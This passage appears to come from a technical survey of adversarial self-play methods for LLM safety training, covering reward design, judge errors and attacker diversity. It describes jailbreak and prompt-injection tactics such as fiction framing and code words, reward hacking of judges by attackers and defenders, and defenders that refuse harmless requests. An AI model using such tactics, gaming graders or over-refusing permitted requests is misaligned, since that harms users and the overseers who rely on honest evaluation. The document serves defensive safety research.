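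−log σ( β · [ log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] )

The winner is y_w, the loser is y_l, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so the quantity is −log ½, or about 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's lowers it to about 0.63. Both probabilities are relative to the reference model, so the formula already includes the penalty for drifting from that model.

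In the version that Paulus and colleagues prefer, the networks in training do not write the exchanges themselves. A slowly moving average of each network's weights does so:

new average = (1 − γ) · old average + γ · current weights

With a small γ, one bad update barely changes the text that the other player sees next. Paulus and colleagues found training much more stable with this averaging. It does not disrupt DPO, which can learn from text that a slightly different model wrote. They regard this as an advantage of DPO over GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several replies from the current model with their average. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable when applied directly to this kind of co-training.

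#### AdvGRPO: taking turns and separating the scores

Bullwinkel and colleagues built their method on GRPO, with several changes to make it work. The attacker trains for a number of steps against a frozen defender, and then the defender trains for the same number of steps against a frozen attacker. When its turn comes, each model has to adapt to an opponent that has changed since it last trained.

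The attacker first trains alone, before it faces the defender that Bullwinkel and colleagues want to train. Its target in this stage is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, because training against a strong target produced attacks that worked better on other models. The attacker starts with single prompts and can move on to conversations, in which it reads each reply before writing its next message. Bullwinkel and colleagues added this stage to keep the defender from dominating. An attacker whose attempts all fail gets nearly the same attack score for each one, so it has little to learn from.

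GPT-4.1 is also the judge, and it gives several scores. The attack score is high when the defender's reply matches the harmful objective and is harmful or detailed. The prompt score measures whether the attacker's text is coherent, keeps to the objective and follows its assigned strategy. For attackers that reason before writing, another score measures whether the reasoning is concise and committed to the task.

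When such scores are added directly, those that vary a lot can outweigh those that vary little. For example, four attacks on one objective might have attack scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 and prompt scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The totals are then 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.9, with an average of 1.1. The third attack falls below this average, so training makes it less likely, even though its prompt score is tied for the highest.

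AdvGRPO instead subtracts the group's average from each kind of score and divides by the standard deviation before adding the scores together. The third attack then gets about −0.58 for its failure and +1 for its prompt, a total of +0.42, so the attacker learns to write more prompts like it. The drawback is that a difference of 0.1 in prompt quality now substantially changes the total, even if it is only noise in the judge's scores.

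Bullwinkel and colleagues mix harmful and harmless requests in each of the defender's batches to discourage it from refusing everything. The defender's reward is 1 minus the attack score on attacks and a helpfulness score on harmless requests. These harmless requests come directly from WildJailbreak's plain set, without passing through the attacker. In Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, the defender also trains on harmless requests that the attacker has made to look like attacks, so a suspicious style is a less reliable sign of harm.

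#### MAGIC, Safety Self-Play and a judge that learns

Wen and colleagues define separate rewards for the attacker and the defender in MAGIC, so one player's gain need not equal the other's loss.

Safety Self-Play is closer to Self-RedTeam. An outside language model scores each reply from 1 to 5 against the usage rules of the model in training. A score of 1 means a refusal or a safe redirection, and 5 means the reply did exactly what the rules forbid. The method converts this score into opposite rewards for the attacker and defender, and a coefficient λ balances attack against defence in their shared update. Replaying past failures gives the defender more practice on kinds of prompts that may be less common among the current attacks.

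The scale gives a safe redirection the same score as a refusal. In Self-RedTeam's table, refusing a harmful prompt scores +2, but a harmless answer that is not a refusal scores 0. Self-RedTeam therefore pushes its defender towards plain refusals, whereas Safety Self-Play and AdvGame also allow replies that steer the user to something safe.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* argues that the zero-sum form stabilises training and prevents degenerate solutions in which both players' rewards rise together. Paulus and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view, that exactly opposed rewards let the attacker win with gibberish. Safety Self-Play limits this problem because its judge scores replies by how far they serve the forbidden intent. Gibberish serves no intent, so it should earn the attacker little.

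*TriPlay-RL* (2026) also trains the judge, as a third player. The judge learns to distinguish unsafe replies, simple refusals and useful guidance, which would let it reward useful guidance more than a simple refusal.

### One set of weights or two

Liu and colleagues share weights between the attacker and defender partly to save memory, and partly because an attacker that starts out identical to the defender can expose the model's own blind spots. An outside attacker might instead lead the defender to overfit to that attacker's patterns.

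Using separate networks let Bullwinkel and colleagues train their attacker first and pair a 14-billion-parameter attacker with a 7-billion-parameter defender. It also let Wallace and colleagues train one attacker against several defenders. The attacker may need this earlier training, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models without refusals do not automatically attack well. A developer who uses the same weights for both roles cannot give the attacker extra training without also changing the defender.

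Liu and colleagues looked for the attacker refusals that worry Paulus and colleagues in several thousand rewrites per model:

| Starting model | Share of rewrites that the attacker refused |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 25.27% |
| Llama 3.1-8B with refusals removed | 7.21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.04% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.11% |

The researchers conclude that the problem is peculiar to Llama, which tends to refuse too much, and the Qwen results support this. But the 7.21% is harder to attribute to the starting model, because that version of Llama had lost most of its refusals before self-play began. In one of its runs, the attacker began to refuse at step 200, but in another run with the same seeds it did not refuse at that step. Some of the refusals may therefore have spread from the defender's training to the attacker. The attacker's refusals reduced the supply of attacks,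 but the defender still became safer in these runs.

*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) argues that the attacker and defender roles inherently conflict when they share weights, and it measures this conflict. For each exchange, it compares the change to the weights that would help the attacker with the change that would help the defender. The cosine similarity of the two changes is −1 if they point in exactly opposite directions, 0 if they are unrelated and +1 if they point in the same direction. In one test on malicious prompts, where separately trained attackers and defenders produced the exchanges, the similarity on the shared weights was −0.00505, with a z-score of −1.04, which is well within what chance could produce. The negative sign fits the argument, but this measurement is weak evidence that the two roles conflict in practice.

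A compromise is to freeze one base model and give each role its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the base model's behaviour. NeuronFeed's *Researchers expose critical flaws in AI safety self play training methods*, an unsigned news summary, attributes such a method to researchers at King's College London and other institutions. It says they found that fully sharing weights only makes a model consistent with itself, and that their adapters gave better safety while training up to 100 times fewer parameters. It also says they warned that one equilibrium of self-play is a defender that always refuses. Self-RedTeam's reward table makes that unlikely as long as harmless prompts keep reaching the defender, because answering them safely would earn it two points more than refusing.

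Adapters weaken the argument about memory use, because two roles can share one large frozen model. AdvGRPO also uses adapters, and switches them off to get its reference model without needing a separate copy. The argument about blind spots still applies, because both players can still start from the same model.

### What a round costs

Liu and colleagues timed self-play against training only the defender on fixed prompts, with the same batch settings.

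| Training | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender only | 1 h 51 min | 1 h 33 min |
| Self-play | 2 h 43 min | 2 h 14 min |
| Defender only, with supervised examples | 3 h 35 min | 2 h 35 min |
| Self-play, with supervised examples | 3 h 33 min | 2 h 59 min |

Without supervised examples, self-play took 47% longer on Llama and 44% longer on Qwen. An increase of about 50% is expected, because every seed yields one reply for the defender to learn from, and the half that pass through the attacker also yield a rewrite to train on. Once both methods included the supervised examples, the gap disappeared on Llama and fell to about 15% on Qwen.

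Methods that compare several outputs generate more text per seed. Self-RedTeam generates one rewrite and one reply for a seed that goes to the attacker. AdvGame generates two rewrites and four replies, and its judge checks both rewrites and makes three comparisons. AdvGRPO repeats the exchange several times for each objective, with up to two outputs per turn of conversation, and sends the results to GPT-4.1 for scoring. The extra text gives each network more to learn from per seed, so these counts alone do not show which method reaches a given level of safety with the least compute.

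## Errors of the judge and how the two players exploit them

The attacker earns reward whenever the judge records a failure, and the defender whenever it records a safe reply, even if the judge is wrong. Training therefore pushes the attacker towards prompts that elicit harmless replies the judge calls harmful, and the defender towards harmful replies the judge calls safe. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

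Co-training can also make the judge's errors matter more over time. The defender learns to fix the real weaknesses that the attacker finds, so attacks on them stop earning reward. But when the attacker finds an error in the judge, the defender may have no better reply to learn, so the attack continues to earn reward. Most methods leave the judge unchanged throughout training, so its errors can outlast the defender's. In GPT-Red, the attacker tests drafts on the defender before submitting one, and the testing tool also returns feedback from judge models. That feedback helps the attacker refine an attack, but could equally help it find the judges' errors.

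### How a small error rate can mislead

Suppose a judge wrongly labels 2% of safe replies as harmful and catches 90% of the harmful ones. Early in training, the defender gives harmful replies to 30% of attacks. The measured success rate per attack is

0.90 × 30% + 0.02 × 70% = 28.4%

This is close to the truth, and only about one recorded success in twenty is false. Later, the defender fails on just 1% of attacks:

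0.90 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% ≈ 2.9%

More than two thirds of the recorded successes are now false. Because of the judge's errors, even a defender that never failed would show an attack success rate of 2%. If the attacker had ten tries at each test case and needed only one success, the same defender would appear to fail in 18% of cases, assuming the errors were independent.

A trained attacker can do much better than this by finding the prompts on which the judge is least reliable. Suppose all the false alarms come from one kind of prompt. This kind makes up 5% of ordinary prompts, and the judge wrongly flags 40% of the safe replies to it. The overall error rate is still 2%, but an attacker that learned to send only this kind of prompt would record a 40% success rate against a defender that never gave a harmful reply.

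The judge's misses cause the opposite problem. At the start, it misses a tenth of the harmful replies, or 3% of all replies. If training removed all the failures the judge could detect and no others, the defender would look safe but still fail on 3% of attacks.

Paulus and colleagues gave their trained attacker ten tries at each HarmBench request, and it broke their Qwen defender on 11.3% of the requests. A judge that wrongly flagged 1.2% of safe replies at random would produce about the same figure even if the defender never failed. Reading the replies is the most direct way to tell real failures from judge errors. When Wallace and colleagues reran a public set of human-written injections on GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model trained on GPT-Red's attacks, the grader recorded one success, which human inspection showed was a grading error.

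### Attackers that change the task

The simplest way for an attacker to earn more reward is to drift away from the seed prompt. When Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker, against a fixed defender, its success rate stayed high, but only about 60% of its rewrites kept the seed's label (harmful or harmless). That is low, because with equal numbers of harmful and harmless seeds, an attacker that turned every seed into a harmful request would score 50%.

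Self-RedTeam's faithfulness reward discourages such changes, but the same classifier determines whether a rewrite is faithful. With all weights set to 1 and formatting ignored, an attacker earns +3 when the classifier labels both its prompt and the defender's answer harmful. If the attacker disguises a harmful prompt so well that the classifier labels it harmless but the answer harmful, the attacker earns −1, the same as when the defender refuses. Training therefore steers the attacker away from disguises that fool the classifier, so the defender gets less practice against them.

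AdvGRPO, from Bullwinkel and colleagues, handles drift by multiplying scores. Its judge gives each attack a mark out of 10 for keeping to the objective, another for following the assigned strategy and a third for fluency. AdvGRPO multiplies the first mark by the sum of the other two and divides by 200. An attack with marks of 1, 10 and 10 scores 0.1, whereas a plain average would give it 0.7. However, an error in the first mark affects the whole score.

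An attacker can also supply the harmful material itself, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call a common failure in training on conversations. Their check sets the prompt score to zero when code blocks, headings or numbered lists suggest that the attacker is answering the request instead of writing an attack. The check takes almost no compute, but it looks only at format, so an attacker could pass by writing the answer in ordinary paragraphs, and a legitimate attack containing a numbered list might fail. The check also does not change the attack score, which has twice the weight of the prompt score.

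GPT-Red's jailbreak filter rejects an attack that already contains the forbidden material and asks only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the reply would give the user little new information. A second filter rejects attacks that do not resemble plausible conversations with a user. This keeps training realistic, but real attackers can write implausible prompts, and the defender gets no practice against the ones this filter removes.

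In training on prompt injections, an attacker could cheat by changing text that a real attacker couldn't reach. An outsider might control part of a web page that an agent reads, but not the search tool that fetched it, so an attacker that could rewrite both could win easily. GPT-Red therefore lets the attacker change only a single tool result or a few unprotected files, usually at a position fixed in advance. Programs and language models check the attack, sometimes including its format and length, and an invalid attack earns zero. An attacker that replaces an image must also preserve the information the defender needs for its original task, because otherwise the defender could fail simply because the answer was missing. Wallace and colleagues describe these checks as highly effective, but base this on a qualitative assessment and give no error rate.

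Checking the attack does not help when the grading rule is wrong. In one of GPT-Red's tasks, the defender's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, and a program checked its replies. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese. The program treated Chinese characters as a violation, so the defender could satisfy it only by ignoring a reasonable request. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often exploit ambiguous cases like this one.

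In another task, the defender had to produce valid JSON, a data format in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. The attacker asked for at least 50 nested levels to try to make the defender lose count. The program would be right to record a failure, but the defender would have failed by miscounting brackets rather than by obeying an instruction it should have ignored. Training on either task could raise the defender's score without making it better at resisting injections. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 include a separate category for attacks that exploit ambiguity in the task or the reward, so progress in that category may partly reflect adaptation to the grader.

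### Defenders that refuse too much

Self-RedTeam and AdvGRPO both make half of the defender's training prompts harmless so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything, which leaves fewer prompts for practicing against attacks.

Training on harmless prompts keeps the defender from refusing everything, but it can still refuse some harmless requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues' Qwen defender answered 99.2% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless requests before co-training, 95.6% after co-training with a 7-billion-parameter attacker, and 88.8% after co-training with a 14-billion-parameter one, although the larger attacker also produced the safer defender. The rate for AdvGame's Llama defender fell much further, from 98.8% to 69.9%, even though its attacker disguised harmless seeds during training. Bullwinkel and colleagues count any reply other than a refusal as compliance, so evasive, useless answers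 would not lower their figures.

Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with two defences that do not train an attacker model. Latent adversarial training disturbs the defender's internal activations rather than its prompts, and trains it to stay safe despite the disturbance. Circuit breakers train a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it begins to produce harmful text. Besides WildJailbreak, the comparison used XSTest, which includes 250 hand-written harmless requests that sound dangerous.

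| Model and training | Failure rate, WildJailbreak | Failure rate, DAN | Disguised harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, original | 67.5% | 54.0% | 98.4% | 92.4% |
| Self-RedTeam | 19.2% | 21.3% | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Latent adversarial training | 13.8% | 1.0% | 82.4% | 0.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 31.2% | 5.0% | 89.2% | 93.6% |
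| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 86.4% | 39.0% | 99.2% | 94.8% |
| Self-RedTeam | 48.4% | 21.7% | 97.6% | 96.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 22.8% | 0.0% | 88.4% | 55.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 86.5% | 36.3% | 99.6% | 95.2% |

Latent adversarial training had the lowest failure rates, but on Llama it refused nearly every harmless XSTest request. Circuit breakers barely helped Qwen, but on Llama they did better than the "modest improvements" that Liu and colleagues describe. On DAN, the failure rate with circuit breakers was less than a quarter of Self-RedTeam's, and the two methods answered harmless requests at similar rates, although Self-RedTeam did better on WildJailbreak. Liu and colleagues say that both rival methods are sensitive to technical choices, such as which layers of the network to modify, so some of the poor results may come from the settings rather than the methods.

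The two tests of over-refusal can also give opposite results, so using only one can miss a failure. After latent adversarial training, Llama answered 82.4% of the disguised harmless requests but only 0.4% of those in XSTest. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama by self-play without private reasoning, it answered 98.5% of XSTest's harmless requests but only about half of the disguised ones.

A defender may also evade the judge by switching language. AdvGRPO scores a reply zero if the request was in English and more than 30% of the reply's letters are non-Latin. This rule is easy to apply, but it would miss a switch to Spanish and would penalize a correct answer to a harmless request for a Russian translation.

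### Comparing replies instead of scoring them

AdvGame's judge picks the better of two outputs, which Paulus and colleagues expect to be harder to exploit than a score. To test this, they had the judge score each reply separately and counted the higher-scoring one as the winner. The training curves looked better for both players with scores than with comparisons. But on tests judged by GPT-4o, the Qwen defender's failure rate rose to 14.1% on HarmBench, 30.8% on WildJailbreak and 20.7% on DAN, two to four times as high as with comparisons. Its score on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 61.3 to 56.3.

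Better training scores with worse results elsewhere are a typical sign of reward hacking. However, Paulus and colleagues point out that different judges produced the two sets of curves, so the apparent improvement during training may mean little. Separate scores may also have been less informative, for example if the judge often gave both replies the same score. The drop on the outside tests is still good evidence that comparisons worked better in this setup, though Paulus and colleagues do not claim that comparisons always work better.

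Comparisons have their own weakness because they always produce a winner. If both replies help with a harmful request, the judge must still pick one, and training makes that reply more likely relative to the other. Scoring each reply separately could show that both were bad.

### Are Self-RedTeam's gains real?

Self-RedTeam relies on separate labels from a single classifier, WildGuard, which also grades some of the tests, so the measured gains could partly reflect WildGuard's errors. In MART, the improvement was much smaller when judged by human raters than when scored by the classifier that had guided the training. Liu and colleagues give three reasons to think that Self-RedTeam's gains do not come from WildGuard's errors.

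In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained with a newer classifier, Qwen3Guard, as the judge and tested with WildGuard. Eight of the eleven safety measures improved compared with the original training, which used WildGuard as the judge. If the original gains had come from exploiting WildGuard, changing the training judge should have made the test results worse. The failure rate on WildJailbreak fell from 48.9% to 44.1%, and on HarmBench's disguised requests from 16.1% to 14.2%. One measure did not change, and the two that worsened were measures of over-refusal. The share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered fell from 96.0% to 94.9%, about the same as before any safety training.

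This shows that the model can improve by WildGuard's standards without training on WildGuard's labels. The original run may still have exploited WildGuard, though. Qwen3Guard is the more capable classifier, so its better labels could have made up for the lost chance to exploit WildGuard. Grading the original model with Qwen3Guard would have tested for exploitation more directly. The experiment also cannot detect errors that both classifiers share.

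The second argument is that the gains also appear with judges that were not used in training. Liu and colleagues ran three automated attack methods against Qwen models of three sizes. HarmBench's own classifier graded two of the methods, and GPT-4o graded the third. The attack success rate fell in all nine comparisons, so WildGuard's errors alone cannot explain the improvement. Some of the drops were small. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate of the method graded by GPT-4o fell from 88% to 80%, or from 44 to 40 of 50 requests.

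The third argument concerns XSTest, StrongREJECT, DAN and OR-Bench, whose prompts come with fixed labels. Liu and colleagues say that these benchmarks do not depend on a guard model and that Self-RedTeam improves on all of them. But Llama's rate of safe replies on StrongREJECT fell from 97.1% to 95.8%. The claim about guard models also needs qualifying, because fixed labels only rule out errors about prompts, such as counting a disguised harmful prompt as harmless. According to the paper's appendix, the safety tests used a classifier to decide whether the model refused or gave a harmful reply, and that classifier can still make mistakes.

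Paulus and colleagues provide a more independent check, although they were testing a competitor to their own method. They used GPT-4o to judge whether replies from Liu and colleagues' trained Qwen2.5-7B model were harmful. The trained model's failure rate was more than 40% lower than the original model's on HarmBench, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, another set of harmful prompts. These results support most of the reported gains.

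On DAN, however, both the original and the trained model failed 36.3% of the time, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%. The two teams' figures for the original model are close, so a generally stricter judge probably does not explain the difference. The judges may have disagreed specifically about the trained model's replies, as would be expected if training had exploited one of them. The teams may also have tested different checkpoints or used different settings.

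## Whether the attacker narrows to a few kinds of attack

Even if the judge never made mistakes, an attacker could earn nearly all its reward from one kind of attack, leaving the defender little practice against other kinds. The evidence on whether a learning defender prevents this is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that their attacker used a range of tactics in self-play but settled on one when it faced a fixed defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their attacker's range of tactics narrowed even in co-training. More recent experiments in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) suggest that a learning defender delays this narrowing but doesn't prevent it.

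### Why reward favours repetition

Suppose that 10% of an attacker's prompts use the novel trick from the running example and 1% use the debugging story. Both always work, and everything else fails. Training can only reinforce what the attacker happens to write, so it reinforces the novel ten times as often. In a simplified attacker that just chooses among tactics, each update raises a tactic's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) in proportion to

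p · (s − s̄)

Here p is the tactic's share of all attacks, s is its success rate and s̄ is the average success rate. The novel gains 0.10 × (1 − 0.11) = 0.089, and the debugging story gains 0.01 × (1 − 0.11) = 0.0089. The more common tactic gains ten times as much, even though the two work equally well.

Small differences in success between attacks also push the attacker toward a few kinds. The penalty for drifting from the original model should preserve some variety, but Self-RedTeam's penalty is so weak that, against a fixed defender, training could multiply the odds of the attacker choosing one attack over another by about 22,000 if it earns just 0.1 more reward.

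A learning defender changes these rewards, because a tactic it has learned to refuse earns a below-average reward and becomes rarer. But the defender could also make the attacker narrower. If it learned to block nine tactics out of ten, the attacker would have only one left that worked. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a learning defender broadens or narrows the range of attacks.

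### Measures of variety

The simplest measures of variety count the words that attacks share. Self-BLEU scores how many short word sequences each attack has in common with the others, so a higher score means more repetition. An attacker can lower the score by rephrasing the same attack.

Other measures use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two embeddings is 1 minus their cosine similarity. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), the measure is the share of its original variety that an attacker keeps:

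ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0), summed over requests b

ADR stands for attack diversity retention, and d_b(u) is the average distance between the attacks the attacker writes for request b after u updates. An ADR of 0.75 means the attacker has lost a quarter of its original variety. The formula only compares attacks on the same request, so differences in topic between requests do not raise the score.

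Embeddings mix up the topic of an attack with its tactic. Beutel and colleagues give the example of two prompts that use the same tactic on different topics, asking for the same kind of satirical article about unrelated crimes. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) clusters the embeddings of 1,000 successful prompts and counts the distinct topics. This is useful for finding out what a model will talk about, but it could miss that every prompt uses the same tactic.

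Liu and colleagues counted tactics directly. They had GPT-4o assign each of about 250 attacks to one of 35 published jailbreak tactics, and then calculated the entropy of the result:

H = Σ p_i · log₂(1/p_i)

Here p_i is the share of attacks that use tactic i. The effective number of tactics is 2^H. If an attacker used four tactics equally often, H would be 2 and the effective number would be 4. If it used one tactic 70% of the time and three others 10% each, H would be about 1.36 and the effective number about 2.6. The calculation for the self-play attacker follows.

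| Tactic | Share of attacks | Contribution to H |
|---|---|---|
| Playing the request down with milder wording | 29.8% | 0.52 |
| Placing the request in a detailed story or context | 27.6% | 0.51 |
| Implying the harm | 24.4% | 0.50 |
| Giving the request a moral justification | 10.7% | 0.35 |
| Using code words or pseudonyms | 6.7% | 0.26 |
| Everything else | 0.8% | about 0.06 |
| Total | 100% | 2.20 |

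The effective number of tactics is 2^2.20, or about 4.6.

### Self-RedTeam: more tactics against a learning defender

The attacker that Liu and colleagues trained against a fixed defender placed the request in a detailed story or context in 214 of 248 attacks (86.3%), and its effective number of tactics was 1.9. It also lost variety in its topics and kept returning to disinformation campaigns, whatever the seed prompt was about. By the embedding measure, the self-play attacks were 17.8% more varied than those from the attacker trained against a fixed defender.

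The difference is smaller for harmless seeds, where the entropies were 2.29 and 1.71, or about 4.9 and 3.3 effective tactics. Most of the collapse therefore seems to come from harmful seeds. Self-play without the extra supervised examples had an entropy of 2.08, so those examples were not the main reason for the variety.

However, when Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning from self-play against a learning defender, the attacks became the least varied of any setup, including the one with a fixed defender. Planning a disguise before writing it apparently mattered at least as much for variety as having an opponent that learned.

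Liu and colleagues also argue that the attacks from self-play are new because the original model assigns them low probability. Perplexity, which is higher for less probable text, was 24.74 for the self-play attacks and 8.62 for the comparison attacks. The comparison attacks came from an attacker trained against a fixed defender according to the main text, but from the untrained model according to the appendix. If the appendix is correct, the figures show only that training changed what the attacker writes. Perplexity could also be high if the attacker had learned to repeat one unusual prompt.

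### AdvGRPO: two remedies that failed

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that GRPO, the algorithm behind AdvGRPO, tends to collapse attack diversity in co-training, but they measured attackers trained against a fixed GPT-4.1. These attackers nearly always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel, as in the running example.

Two attempted remedies act on the attacker's choice of individual tokens. One is an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for being less predictable in the first five tokens of its prompt, where the framing is usually set. The bonus applies only when predictability passes a threshold, and it grows when the attacker is performing poorly. It was hard to tune. Attacks stayed coherent at a maximum weight of 0.1 but turned into gibberish at 0.15. The other remedy, on-policy entropy-flow optimization, finds which tokens in an update would raise the attacker's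 entropy and which would lower it, then adjusts their weights so that the two effects cancel out.

| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | Entropy balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy at the end of training | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate on test requests | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Word overlap (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

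The entropy bonus made the attacks somewhat more varied but lowered their success rate by about ten percentage points. The attacker also wrote about documentaries, screenplays and training courses, which Bullwinkel and colleagues regard as surface variations on the same strategy. Balancing the entropy changed little, and the thriller remained dominant. Its correction was small throughout, so there was apparently little token-level imbalance to correct.

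This makes sense if the problem is the attacker's choice of strategy. An attacker can write many thrillers that differ in nearly every word, and as long as thrillers work, it earns no extra reward for trying anything else. The comparison shows that the remedies failed, but it doesn't show how much variety training had removed, because it leaves out the untrained attacker.

### What could explain the difference

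The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. In both, attackers narrowed against a fixed defender. They disagree about co-training, for which Bullwinkel and colleagues give no separate diversity figures. Tava gives co-training figures from three runs that paired a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, as the defender.

| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGRPO | Tava |
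|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's algorithm | REINFORCE++ | GRPO | GRPO |
| Networks | One, shared | Two | Two |
| Attacker at the start of co-training | Untrained | Already trained against GPT-4.1 | Untrained |
| Attacker's reward | Game result, faithfulness and format | Attack success and prompt quality | Attack success only |
| Attacks compared | Across many seeds | On the same request | On the same request |

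Each of Tava's rounds updated the attacker twice and the defender once. The attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 harmful requests before each of its updates. After 12 rounds, the three attackers kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their original variety. The share of requests on which their first attack broke the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

The attackers took time to narrow, and two of them first became more varied. ADR reached 1.41 after one update in one run and 1.66 after two updates in another. None of the three runs met Tava's criterion for reduced diversity after four or eight rounds, but all of them met it after twelve. Someone running a shorter experiment could therefore have concluded that co-training preserves variety.

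In the follow-up, Tava trained one attacker against a frozen defender and co-trained another with a learning defender, using the same starting models and random seed. After 12 updates, the attacker facing the frozen defender kept 49.6% of its variety, and the co-trained one kept 89.1%. This supports Liu and colleagues' view that a learning opponent helps preserve variety. But there was only one run of each kind, and in the three earlier co-training runs, the attackers had dropped below 75% by the twelfth update. The 89.1% may be unusually high by chance, in which case the benefit of a learning defender is smaller than the comparison suggests.

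Tava also looked for when in training the narrowing begins. From the first update, successful attacks were less varied than the full set of attacks. An attack that most resembled an earlier success was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than one that most resembled a failure. This advantage was present with a frozen defender and persisted after a defender update, so the updates were not making whole families of attacks ineffective. Halving the attacker's learning rate and limiting the number of attacks in each update made little difference. Longer attacks explained only part of the fall in ADR. Tava concludes that some attacks have a lasting advantage and that a reward for success alone pushes the attacker towards them, but it did not test this by changing the reward.

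The strength of the defender may explain part of the difference from Self-RedTeam, because an attacker has little reason to abandon an attack that the defender is slow to learn to resist. In Tava's three original runs, the median success rate against the current defender rose from 4.2% in the first three updates to 40.1% in the last three, so the attacker improved faster than the defender. Each defender update used at most 64 successful attacks. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker's success declined as the defender improved.

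AdvGRPO's attacker was also at a disadvantage because it trained against a fixed GPT-4.1 before co-training, the setting in which Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the narrow attacks. It may have started co-training already writing mostly thrillers, with few other attacks for training to reinforce.

The training algorithm could also affect whether the attacker narrows. GRPO compares attacks on the same request with one another, whereas REINFORCE++ compares each attack with the average for the whole batch. Sharing weights might also keep the attacker changing, because every update to the defender changes the attacker. None of these studies changes only the algorithm or only the number of networks, so neither explanation has been tested directly.

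Finally, the measures differ. Tava compares attacks on one request at a time, so an attacker that always used a story for fraud and always used code words for weapons would look narrow by that measure, while Liu and colleagues would count two tactics. This difference cannot explain the whole gap, because Liu and colleagues' attacker looked narrow in their own count when it faced a fixed defender.

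### Whether variety makes a stronger defender

A defender trained against more kinds of attack should be better at resisting unfamiliar ones, but the evidence for this is limited. Self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks, so comparing defenders trained with and without private reasoning is a partial test. The table makes this comparison for defenders trained without the extra supervised examples. In each cell, the first figure is with private reasoning and the second is without.

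| Starting model | Failure rate, WildJailbreak | Failure rate, DAN | Disguised harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.0% / 31.6% | 12.7% / 16.8% | 94.8% / 89.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.8% / 37.3% | 5.8% / 17.1% | 94.0% / 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.2% / 30.8% | 4.0% / 8.2% | 95.5% / 94.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 14.0% / 2.4% | 24.6% / 14.0% | 85.2% / 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B with refusals removed | 53.6% / 6.2% | 53.7% / 4.5% | 91.8% / 47.0% |

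The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was about as robust without private reasoning. Its failure rate was slightly higher on WildJailbreak but lower on HarmBench's disguised requests (3.1% without reasoning, 4.6% with it). The Llama defenders without reasoning look far safer, but they refused about half of the disguised harmless requests, so much of the improvement probably came from refusing anything suspicious.

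DAN is the exception among the Qwen results. All three models failed more often on it without private reasoning, and the 7-billion-parameter model failed nearly three times as often. The training seeds came from WildJailbreak, not DAN, so one would expect this pattern if narrow attacks left the defender weaker on unfamiliar jailbreaks. But a defender without private reasoning also can't think about a prompt before it replies, which could raise its failure rate on DAN regardless of the attacks it trained on.

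Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect a similar weakness in AdvGRPO. Co-training with a 7-billion-parameter attacker cut their defender's failure rate on WildGuardTest from 23.7% to 2.0%. On DAN, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 25.7%, which is well above AdvGame's rate. They say the narrow attacks "may explain" this result. They stop training the defender once the attack reward levels off, because further training risks overfitting it to those attacks.

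A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a defender against attackers that succeed equally often but differ in variety. Neither Self-RedTeam nor AdvGRPO includes such an experiment. It would be hard to arrange, because making an attacker more varied usually makes it less successful, and training against a weaker attacker also produces a weaker defender.

### Paying the attacker for variety

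Beutel and colleagues put variety into the attacker's reward. They first have a language model produce many specific goals, each with its own test of success, so that the attacker cannot earn everything from one topic. The attacker then writes a series of attacks on the same goal and sees its earlier attempts. Its reward is a product:

R = success × similarity to an example × novelty × brevity

The similarity term applies only to the first attack in a series and keeps it close to an example of the goal. The novelty term applies to later attacks and equals 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt, before some rescaling. An attack that works perfectly but has a similarity of 0.9 to an earlier one therefore earns about 0.1 from the product of success and novelty, whereas one that scores 0.5 for success and has a similarity of 0.4 earns 0.3. The brevity term is meant to stop the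 attacker from making its prompts look original by padding them with arbitrary text.

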